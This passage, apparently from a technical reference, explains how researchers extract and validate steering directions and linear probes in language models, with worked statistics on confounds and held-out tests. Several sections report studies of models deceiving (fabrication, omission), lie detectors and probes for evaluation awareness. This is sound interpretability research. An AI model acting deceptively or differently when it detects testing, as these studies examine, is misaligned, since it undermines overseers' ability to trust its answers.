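| Subject | Business results | "The quarter", which could be a school term |
| Likely length and layout | Several sentences with a greeting and a sign-off | A line or two |
| Likely content | Figures and results | Personal impressions |
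| Telling words in the prompt | "professional", "performance" | "friend" |

Some of these differences, such as keeping personal impressions out of a report, are arguably part of formality. The medium is separate from formality, since people write casual emails and formal text messages.

Averaging over many pairs removes a difference only if it changes from pair to pair. Suppose that being about an email adds a vector k to the activation, and that emails appear in a share p of the formal prompts and a share q of the informal ones. If the trait adds s, the mean difference is

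v = s + (p − q)k.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the direction contains 0.7k, and writing 5,000 more pairs in the same way would not change that. Venkatesh and Kurapath generated their pairs from templates, which makes recurring differences more likely. Their sentiment example is much better controlled, because both prompts ask for a product review and only the opinion changes. A formality pair could similarly ask for a formal and a casual email to the same colleague about the same sales figures.

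A researcher can detect a confound by building a test set that reverses its usual pairing with the trait. If formality is confounded with medium, the test set would contain formal text messages and casual emails. If the direction gives the casual emails higher scores, it mostly reflects the medium.

Von Klinski and colleagues built such a test for obedience, because a false answer to a question usually also disobeys the request to answer it. They asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the existing lie detectors had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the obedient false answer as more truthful. The exception reached 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests, including the persona answers, where its AUROC was 0.196.

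They then trained a new probe on data that included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. The true answer to those questions was the disobedient one, so obedience was no longer a reliable cue. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, as expected, since its training data was built to remove that confound. It also scored 0.976 when true and false answers both followed a persona prompt, a format it had not seen in training. Other confounds probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests but only 0.171 on the persona answers under a shared prompt.

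Another fix is to hold the correlated behaviour constant. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for whether the model treats a user as trustworthy. If the assistant helps trustworthy users and refuses suspicious ones, the resulting direction could be one for refusal. The researcher can write a second version with the same kinds of user in which the assistant refuses everyone, so that refusal is part of both averages and largely cancels in the subtraction. The wording of the refusals still differs if the assistant first acknowledges that the trustworthy user means well. A third version in which the assistant helps everyone would show whether the direction depends on which behaviour the researcher holds constant.

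A researcher can also look for unwanted components in a direction after extracting it. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, did this with a contrast between answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions. They matched each activation from a medical answer with the most similar one from a general answer and subtracted the two. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference as a weighted sum of about four vectors from a fixed list of 16. They steered the model with each vector, had a language model describe the effect, and kept those with distinct and relevant effects.

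Two to four vectors survived for each model and layer. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the four vectors added cell-signalling terms, medical procedures, discussion of research studies, and diseases to the responses. One vector in Llama 3.1 8B mainly made the model use the word "patients". Steering with the full mean difference produced a mixture of effects that varied with the instruction. To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues named the main concept that steering added to each response, then calculated how similar those concepts were across 128 instructions. The average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the mean differences and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate vectors.

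Some of this gain comes from selection, because they discarded vectors with unclear effects. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen activation differences produced part of the improvement. Even after filtering, the vector for research studies sometimes brought in computer hardware. A contrast as broad as medicine against everything else was also likely to contain several concepts. The result shows that one mean difference can combine several separately steerable effects, but the mean difference from a tightly matched set of sycophancy scenarios might combine fewer.

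### One direction serves all examples

Even if the two sets differ only in the trait, the trait may not change every activation in the same way. Suppose sycophancy scenarios include praise for bad work, which shifts activations by p, and giving in to objections, which shifts them by g. Let p and g have equal length and be at right angles. With equal numbers of each, the mean difference is

v = (p + g)/2.

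The extracted direction v has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both p, the direction for praise, and g, the direction for giving in. Adding v to any activation adds half of p and half of g, so a response to a bad poem gets half the shift towards praise plus an unrelated shift towards giving in.

The separation score could still look excellent. Moving from a matched activation to its praise partner raises the score along v by p·v = ‖p‖²/2, and the score rises by the same amount in a giving-in pair. Every trait example would therefore score above its partner, although v is not the right shift for any of them. If g pointed exactly opposite to p, the mean difference would be zero.

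Deception comes in different forms too. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) separates fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out relevant facts). In scenarios that did not instruct Llama 3.1 70B to deceive, a three-way probe correctly labelled 93 per cent of fabrications, 77 per cent of omissions and 95 per cent of honest answers. The two forms therefore produce different activations, but this doesn't show that they need two directions, because a probe could also tell them apart if fabrications lay further along a shared one.

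A more direct check is to extract one direction from each form of the trait, compare the directions by cosine similarity, and test each on the other form. Researchers can also compare each pair's difference with the mean difference, a measure of agreement they use to predict whether steering will work. But single differences are noisy, so low agreement doesn't always mean the trait has several forms. Averaging the differences within each form before comparing them removes much of that noise.

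### The chosen layer and position carry the trait

The fourth assumption is that the trait is present at the layer and token where the researcher records activations. It may not yet be present in the early layers, or at a token that comes before the behaviour, but the two sets of activations can still separate there for other reasons.

Von Klinski and colleagues' rule was to use each probe at the earliest layer where it reached its highest AUROC on held-out examples from its own dataset. For the 2025 probe built from honest and dishonest instructions, this rule would have selected layer 4 of 80. A model has done little processing by that layer, so the probe was probably detecting words in the instructions. They used layer 22 instead, based on the probe's performance on a separate role-play dataset.

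Luikham tested a probe trained on instructed deception on answers the model gave without such an instruction, and found that its accuracy changed sharply with depth. In one run, the balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on deceptive and honest answers, was 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.873 at layer 35. A researcher who had tried only layer 25 would have concluded that the probe did not work on uninstructed answers.

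Training a probe at every layer and position and testing it on held-out scenarios cannot settle which position to use for steering. In Luikham's results, when the model deceived without instruction, a probe at the last prompt token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53, compared with 0.93 for a probe on the response tokens. Yet steering with the mean difference from the last prompt token suppressed deception better than steering with the mean difference from the response tokens. To measure this, a judge scored fabrication and omission from 0 to 100 in the model's answers to prompts that gave it an incentive to deceive.

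| Source of the direction, with coefficient −1 | Fabrication score | Omission score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Last prompt token | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Response tokens | 20.4 | 55.2 |

The direction from the response tokens, where the probe worked well, increased both kinds of deception when subtracted. Scaling may explain why the direction from the last prompt token steered better. The probe there had an AUROC of 0.604, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.37 if the scores follow bell curves. The two averages were close together relative to the spread, so individual examples were hard to classify. Luikham scaled every direction to length 1 before steering, so a small difference between the averages produced as large a push as a big one. A researcher who kept only positions with good separation would have discarded the better steering direction.

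### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour share a state

Most pipelines instruct the model to show the trait. This assumes that the instruction produces the same internal state as when the trait appears without one, which is usually the case that matters. For example, a user who worries about sycophancy is usually worried about a chatbot that flatters without being told to.

Luikham tested this for deception. Every scenario gave the model a role, a fact and a question about the fact. In one instructed scenario, a delivery vehicle had needed remote help, and the system prompt told the model to answer deceptively about whether it had completed the delivery on its own. The spontaneous scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive but did not instruct it to. In one of them, a missing safety guard had injured a factory worker, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. A judge labeled the spontaneous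 answers honest or deceptive.

Probes trained on one kind of deception worked on the other, but not equally well in both directions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | Instructed answers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous answers | Instructed answers | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous answers | Spontaneous answers | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts, last token | Spontaneous answers | 0.893 | 0.918 |

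The last row shows the best transfer result from instructed to spontaneous deception among several combinations of token positions, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Despite the perfect score in the first row, transfer failed when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A three-way probe trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5 per cent of honest spontaneous answers, but only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions.

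Over the response tokens at layer 35, the directions from instructed and spontaneous deception share a component but are far from identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication (an angle of 59 degrees) and 0.44 for omission (64 degrees), compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

Steering also carried over. Luikham added directions from the last prompt token while the model answered the spontaneous prompts.

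| Direction and coefficient | Fabrication score | Omission score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed, +1 | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous, +1 | 45.9 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, −1 | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous, −1 | 3.6 | 14.0 |

Six random directions at +1 left fabrication between 3.9 and 7.3 and omission between 37.1 and 51.7, so the increases were not a general effect of disturbing the model. Luikham concludes that directions from instructed deception generally steer better. They did for fabrication, but on these prompts the spontaneous direction was slightly better at both increasing and reducing omission. The experiment covers one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

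Herbster and colleagues provide further evidence that directions extracted from instructed scenarios can work in other settings. They applied one such direction, for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, to *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with one steering method and 80 per cent with another. The win rate is an indirect measure of honesty, because crewmates would also win more often if steering made the impostors worse players in other ways.

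They also steered a version of the model that had become less honest after training on risky financial advice. Its score on an honesty benchmark had fallen from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent, and steering raised it to 79.4 or 74.6 per cent, depending on the method. In a separate test, the same direction raised the original model's score from 53.6 to 81.2 or 75.5 per cent. The direction is therefore useful for increasing honesty with or without the extra training, but these results do not show that the training had changed the model along that direction.

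Transfer can fail for reasons other than the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that lie detectors trained on one dataset wrongly flagged many more honest answers when applied to another, sometimes too many for practical use. The datasets also differed in topic and format, so this result does not isolate the effect of instructing a model to lie. Luikham's comparison comes closer to isolating it because both settings used short role descriptions followed by a question.

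To check a sycophancy direction, a researcher would need answers in which the model flattered or gave in without being told to, along with honest answers to similar questions. Spontaneous examples can be hard to collect. Luikham planned to include a third form of deception, misleading statements that are technically true, but had difficulty producing spontaneous examples of it. For a rare trait, a direction extracted from instructed behaviour may be the only one available, but a good score on instructed examples doesn't show how well it works on spontaneous ones.

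### The data single out one direction

Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication, taken from the last prompt token, had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 at layer 35, yet directions of both kinds from that token increased fabrication. Nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently have similar effects, which conflicts with the sixth assumption, that the scenarios and the steering results together identify one vector as the model's direction for the trait.

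Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that no steering test can identify one. Let o be the model's logits, which are the raw scores it converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small steering coefficient c, adding cv changes them approximately to

o + cJv,

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Suppose some vector n has no effect on the logits, so that Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv, and steering with v + n gives the same output as steering with v. Any multiple of n would work too, so infinitely many directions fit the same steering results.

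The argument requires such an n to exist. A language model has many more logits than numbers in an activation, so J could in principle have no vector with exactly zero effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the claim by measuring how activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. This is only indirect evidence about J, because pushing an activation along a direction in which it varies little could still change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between this variation and J.

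Their main experiment tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with directions for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with v, then with v plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the trait in the responses to 100 new prompts. They measured the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations, as in d-prime. Averaged over ten random vectors, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. It was larger in other tests, reaching 0.29 for sentiment with a different set of random vectors and about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on one set of prompts.

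Adding vectors perpendicular to v changed the model's output, although it had little consistent effect on the trait. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the logits directly, it changed them by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as v had. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more. But replacing v also removes its effect, so it should change the logits more even if every direction matters. If all directions had equal effects, adding a perpendicular vector would produce about 1/√2, or 0.71, of the change from replacing v. The ratios for Qwen were close to this, at 0.67 to 0.73.

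The trait scores barely changed for a simpler reason. Let t be the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the trait score fastest. To a first approximation, the effect of adding v on the score depends only on t·v. An activation has 4,096 numbers, so v can change in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to t without changing that effect. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to t, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so adding one usually has little effect on the trait even if it changes the wording.

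Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that v is how the model represents sycophancy, or that every component of v contributes to the effect, though it is good evidence that adding v changes the behaviour. Not every vector steers the model, as Luikham's random directions show. The extraction isn't arbitrary either, since a given set of scenarios and a given formula produce a definite vector. But two vectors that steer equally well can separate the scenarios differently, because a component with no effect on the output can still vary between the sets.

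A researcher can measure how much a direction depends on the particular scenarios by splitting them randomly in half and extracting a direction from each half. Let s be the mean difference one would get with unlimited scenarios of the same kind, n the number of pairs in each half, and T the variance of the pair differences, summed over all their entries. The cosine similarity between the two directions should be roughly

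‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + T/n).

With ‖s‖² = 4 and T = 100, the similarity between the two halves' directions would be 0.50 for 25 pairs in each half and 0.94 for 400. A low value indicates too few scenarios. A high value does not rule out a confound, because both halves would contain it. Extracting another direction from scenarios that a different person wrote in a different format tests for a confound. If the two directions still differ with plenty of data, steering with each one and with their shared component shows which parts affect the trait.

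## Checking what a perfect separation score shows

In the example with six activations, logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant both reached an in-sample AUROC of 1.00, measured on the same activations used to find the directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a researcher can get perfect in-sample separation even from random labels.

### Fitted classifiers can separate random labels

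Suppose a researcher has 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each and labels each one "trait" or "no trait" by tossing a coin. Finding a direction w such that w·h = 1 for every activation h in the first group and w·h = −1 for every h in the second means solving 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, so some linear classifier separates the two groups perfectly however the coin lands.

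Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count, which he also published in a better-known paper of 1965. For p points in N dimensions, a linear classifier with its threshold at zero can separate

C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, N−1)]

labellings, where C(p−1, i) on the right is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1. The points must be in general position, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, defines as any N or fewer of them being linearly independent. Four points in two dimensions give 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. When p is no larger than N, the formula gives 2ᵖ, which is every labelling. The share falls to one half at p = 2N, so in 4,096 dimensions even 8,192 randomly labelled activations have an even chance of being separable.

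Cover also asked whether the training points determine the class of a new point. They never do when there are no more training points than dimensions, because a boundary that separates the training points perfectly can put the new point in either class. His analysis assumes random labels. It also doesn't account for the clustering of examples by class or for training methods that place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes, both of which help real probes.

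The theorem holds however little the activations vary in most dimensions, so a classifier without a penalty can exploit tiny differences. The Fisher discriminant is an extreme case when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as the constant added to the covariance matrix shrinks to zero, the discriminant's direction approaches the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all the variation within the classes. Along that direction, all trait examples have the same score, and all non-trait examples share a different score. The in-sample d-prime is therefore infinite, as it would be with random labels.

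### The mean difference on pure noise

The mean difference does not search for a boundary, but it can also separate noise. The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose each class has n activations, and all of them come from one distribution with D independent entries, each with average 0 and variance 1. The classes do not differ, so there is nothing to find. The mean difference is

v = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n.

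The score of a₁ along v includes the term a₁·a₁/n, because a₁ helped to produce v. This term is about D/n, since a₁·a₁ adds up D squares that each average 1. Every trait activation gains about D/n in this way and every non-trait activation loses as much, which puts the class averages 2D/n apart. The rest of each score comes from chance overlaps with about 2n other activations. Each overlap has variance D and enters with a factor of 1/n, so together they have variance 2D/n. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

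in-sample d-prime ≈ (2D/n) / √(2D/n) = √(2D/n).

A new activation did not contribute to v, so its score along v is not shifted toward its own class. Held-out scores therefore average zero in both classes, and the expected AUROC is 0.5.

Real activations vary more along some directions than others. In that case, D in the formula becomes the participation ratio of the covariance matrix,

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

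where the λs are the variances along the matrix's principal axes. Thirty equal variances give D = 30, but two variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis.

The same reasoning covers a real trait. Let the two classes have a true d-prime of 3 along the ideal direction. Noise adds 2D/n to the squared length of v, which makes the in-sample d-prime √(9 + 2D/n) and the held-out d-prime 9/√(9 + 2D/n). With n = 100 in each class:

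| True d-prime | D | In-sample d-prime | In-sample AUROC | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 4,096 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 (pure noise) | 30 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The in-sample scores for pure noise and for a strong trait are almost the same when D is 4,096 but far apart when D is 30. Language models are probably closer to the D = 30 case. Venkatesh and Kurapath found noticeable variation along 60 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and if D were near 60, noise would give an in-sample AUROC of about 0.78. A perfect in-sample score is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a mean difference than when it comes from a fitted probe, but only if D is small. A researcher can estimate D from the stored activations, although the estimate will be too low if there are few examples.

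### Held-out scenarios, split by topic

The checks below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The first is to extract the direction v from some scenarios and score it on others, which removes the increase in the score that comes from testing v on the same activations used to compute it.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, needed this check because he trained probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples. He used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the examples into five groups, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every group has been scored. He chose the strength of the penalty by a second cross-validation inside the training groups, so the scored examples did not influence any choice about the probe. Results found on the training examples can disappear entirely under this check, as they did in a medical study described in a later section.

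The separation score can depend on how the researcher divides the scenarios between extraction and testing. The persona-vector design uses 40 questions and five pairs of system prompts, which gives ten responses to each question. If the researcher holds out a random fifth of the responses, nearly all of them will answer a question that also has responses in the extraction set. If every flattering answer about one novel calls it "luminous", the direction can reflect that word and score well on the held-out answers about that novel without capturing flattery in general.

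Splitting by question prevents this, and splitting by topic also helps when six of the questions are about novels. *Before the Choice* (2026) groups its scenarios into families for this reason, and reports scores on families left out of training. The system prompts also need to be split, because if all five pairs appear on both sides, the direction may only detect those instructions.

Strict splits leave few test examples. Extracting from 30 questions under three pairs of prompts, and testing on the other ten questions under the other two pairs, leaves 20 responses in each class. For a useless direction and m independent examples per class, the standard error of the AUROC is

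√((2m + 1) / (12m²)),

which is 0.09 for m = 20. A useless direction would then score anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68 about 95 per cent of the time. The true range is wider, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Sadeghi and Becker allow for this by resampling each question together with all its answers when they calculate their margins of error.

A low held-out score may also result from too few training scenarios. In *Before the Choice*, the score on one control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 scenarios to 852.

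### Shuffled labels

A held-out score of 0.65 might be luck, especially if it is the best of many scores. To check, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, and records the score. Doing this a few hundred times shows what scores the procedure produces by chance.

Jalal-Kamali used probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations just before it responded to predict whether it would ask a clarifying question or answer. The probe at the best layer had a balanced accuracy of 0.866. He shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer he tested, and from layer 16 onward the score with the real labels was higher than every score with shuffled labels. That gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest that 200 shuffles can produce.

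The shuffled runs have to repeat every choice the researcher made with the real labels. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predicted whether a model had answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But at the best layers, it averaged about 0.56 across four models and four styles of writing, and reached 0.622 in one case. The real scores, between 0.71 and 0.77, are still clearly higher, but they should be compared with the best-layer shuffled scores rather than with 0.5. Someone who picks the best of 384 candidates should also take the best of 384 in every shuffled run, or score the winner on a third set of scenarios that wasn't used to pick it.

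Shuffling the labels rules out luck and the effect of choosing among candidates. It cannot reveal a confound, because it breaks the labels' link to the confound as well as to the trait. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart. It reached 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation, with a p-value below 0.0002 from 5,000 shuffles. But each type of reasoning had its own dataset, and a probe trained to identify the dataset also reached 100 per cent.

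Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, roughly chance, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format. This conclusion is too strong because the dataset and the type of reasoning coincide exactly in their data. Removing one necessarily removed the other, so their data cannot show which the probe had found.

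### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorising individual words. Their probes labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

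| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network was far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

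A sycophancy direction could separate the two sets by reflecting the particular system prompts or topics rather than sycophancy. To check for the effect of the prompts, a researcher with five in each set could randomly split the ten into two groups of five, extract a direction between the groups, and test it on new questions under the same ten prompts. If this also gives an AUROC near 1, the activations distinguish the individual prompts, and the sycophancy direction may reflect only which prompt was used.

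A second design keeps a suspected confound and removes the trait. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

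The same design can detect the topic imbalance that vetting may cause. Suppose 80 of the 100 trait responses and 20 of the 100 others are about poems, and the rest are about arithmetic. A direction that picks up only the topic would score the trait response higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pairs and tie in another 32 per cent. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.80. Shuffling the labels within each topic would give a control score close to that, so a real AUROC of 0.85 would be only about 0.05 above the control.

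*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original control task as unnatural. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control gives it one label everywhere, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task even though other tests suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper attributes this to the activations already identifying each word, so a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the power of the probe. Either cause of a high control score is a reason for caution when testing a trait direction, because the direction could have scored well without the trait.

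### Scenarios in another format or genre

A control task covers only the confounds the researcher has thought of. Scenarios in a different format can expose others, because a cue that accompanies the trait in one format will often be missing in another. For a sycophancy direction extracted from opposed system prompts, the test could use conversations with no system prompt in which a user objects to a correct answer. A test further from the original format could use letters of recommendation.

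*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes trained to estimate language learners' writing proficiency failed on text collections they had not been trained on. The study's explanation is that the probes had relied on cues such as a text's language and topic, which happened to correlate with proficiency in the training data.

The new test set can have its own confounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses contrasting pairs to extract a direction for whether a model is being tested or used for real. It then scores the direction on prompts from MASK, a set of test questions, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and reports AUROCs of at least 0.7. The two collections differ in many ways besides their purpose, so a direction for something like formal wording might also separate them.

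As a control, the study scored random directions and found an average AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models. That average would be about 0.5 regardless, because a random draw is equally likely to produce a direction v or its opposite −v, and if v has an AUROC of 0.8, −v has an AUROC of 0.2. Comparing probes with simple cues is more informative. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only the length of the prompt or the presence of special tokens. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.9, a probe that scores 0.92 may be detecting little besides length.

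Scores should be compared within each format. Suppose the class averages are 2 and 8 in the original format and 12 and 18 in the new one, with the same spread. The old threshold of 5 would label nearly everything in the new format as showing the trait, so accuracy would fall to about 50 per cent, but the AUROC would stay the same. Transfer can also fail because the trait takes different forms, such as praise and giving in, so a low score does not prove that the original direction was a confound.

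### Comparing candidates when AUROC reaches 1.0

Many candidates may pass these checks with a held-out AUROC of 1.0, and AUROC then cannot rank them. With 100 examples per class, it depends on the order within 10,000 pairs. If the scores follow bell curves, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is:

| D-prime | Wrong pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 23 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.0001 |

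Candidates with d-primes of 6 and 12 would both almost certainly have an AUROC of exactly 1.0. D-prime distinguishes them because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It has to be calculated directly from the scores, because converting an AUROC of exactly 1.0 gives an infinite d-prime.

AUROC and d-prime can also give different results when AUROC is below 1.0. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes from one model to another and compared them with the target model's own probes. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the AUROC in excess of 0.5, but only 65 to 79 per cent of the d-prime.

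Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use another measure without an upper limit, the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2),

where the total variance adds up the variances of all the entries in the activation. In the example with six activations, the mean difference is (2, 1), with squared length 5. The total variances are 5 and 1, so the ratio is 5/6, or 0.83. D-prime counts only the variation along the direction, whereas this ratio counts variation in every dimension. It describes a layer and position, and gives every formula at that location the same value. On pure noise its in-sample value is about 1/n whatever D is, which makes 0.01 the baseline for 100 examples per class. Bhattarai and Alhanai use it to predict steering, a use that belongs with choosing among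 candidates.

Both measures depend on how varied the scenarios are. Writing every scenario from one template reduces the variation within each class, which raises d-prime and the ratio even if the trait shifts the activations no further. The measures are therefore useful for ranking candidates from the same scenarios, but if one set of scenarios gives a higher value than another, it may only be because that set is more repetitive.

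### What a direction that passes has shown

If a direction v passes every check, the researcher can claim, for example, that the average activation over a response at layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B differs along v between flattering and accurate responses, on topics and in formats not used to extract v. Luck, memorised prompts and the confounds that the researcher tested are then unlikely to explain the separation. This is enough to justify using v as a detector on similar text.

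A probe can predict what a model will do from information about the prompt alone, so a perfect separation score does not show that the model uses v to decide what to write. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had not written any of the responses. It predicted whether the 70-billion-parameter model would ask for clarification with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Ambiguous prompts make such questions more likely, and any competent model can represent that a prompt is ambiguous. The same kind of probe reached 0.866 on the large model's own activations, but he notes that some of the difference may come from the large model representing the prompt in more detail.

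## Testing a direction by adding it during generation

Researchers test a candidate direction by having the model answer the same questions with and without the direction added, then comparing the answers. A poor set-up can make a useless direction look effective or hide the effect of a good one.

### Setting up the test

The researcher starts by finding questions on which the unsteered model shows little of the trait. For sycophancy, "I think the world is flat. Do you agree?" works well because most chat models correct the claim. If a judge gives the unsteered answers an average trait score of 10 out of 100, steering can raise the score by up to 90 points, but if the average is 85, it can add only 15. Testing a negative coefficient requires a setting in which the model already flatters people. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) covered both cases in *Steering at the Source*. They asked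 20 questions that they had not used for extraction, each under five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that do not, which gave 200 answers per trait.

Next, the researcher decides at which layer and tokens to add the vector. Tan and colleagues added it only at the last token, where the model chooses its answer letter. Izawa and colleagues wanted to change whole answers, so they added it at every token of the response. Adding it to the question's tokens too changes how later layers process the question. The size of the intervention therefore depends on these choices as well as on the coefficient.

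The size of the push also depends on the lengths of the vectors. As a share of the activation's length, it is

c‖v‖ / ‖h‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If activations at a layer have a typical length of 40 and v has length 2, a coefficient of 1 adds a vector 5 per cent as long as the activation, and a coefficient of 20 adds one that is just as long. At a layer where activations have length 160, the same coefficient of 20 adds only 25 per cent.

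The model then writes answers at each coefficient, including zero, and a judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence. A model that samples its tokens can give a different answer each time, so Izawa and colleagues averaged their results over five runs.

### Searching for a coefficient

A small coefficient may have no visible effect, and a large one may produce nonsense. The toolkit traitinterp looks for the strongest steering that keeps the text readable, using five questions and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. At each layer, it starts with the coefficient that makes the added vector as long as a typical activation. It then multiplies the coefficient by 1.3 if the average coherence is above 77 out of 100, and by 0.85 otherwise. After five steps, it keeps the coherent result with the largest rise in the trait score.

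With an activation length of 40 and a vector length of 2, the search starts at 40/2 = 20. The scores below are invented, and the unsteered trait score is 10. The example ignores momentum, a refinement that carries over part of the previous step.

| Step | Coefficient | Length of added vector | Coherence | Trait score | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 93 | 30 | 1.3 |
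| 2 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 86 | 44 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 67.6 | 58 | 61 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 57.5 | 79 | 52 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 37.3 | 74.7 | 41 | 70 | – |

The search keeps the coefficient of 28.7, which raised the trait score by 42 points. The score was higher at steps 3 and 5, but the answers there were too garbled to count.

Five steps can reach coefficients from 20 × 0.85⁴ = 10.4 to 20 × 1.3⁴ = 57.1, so the added vector is always at least half as long as the activation. This is a large change, since adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns an activation by 45 degrees. If a model's text becomes incoherent when the added vector is 20 per cent as long as the activation, all five steps fail, although a smaller coefficient might have worked.

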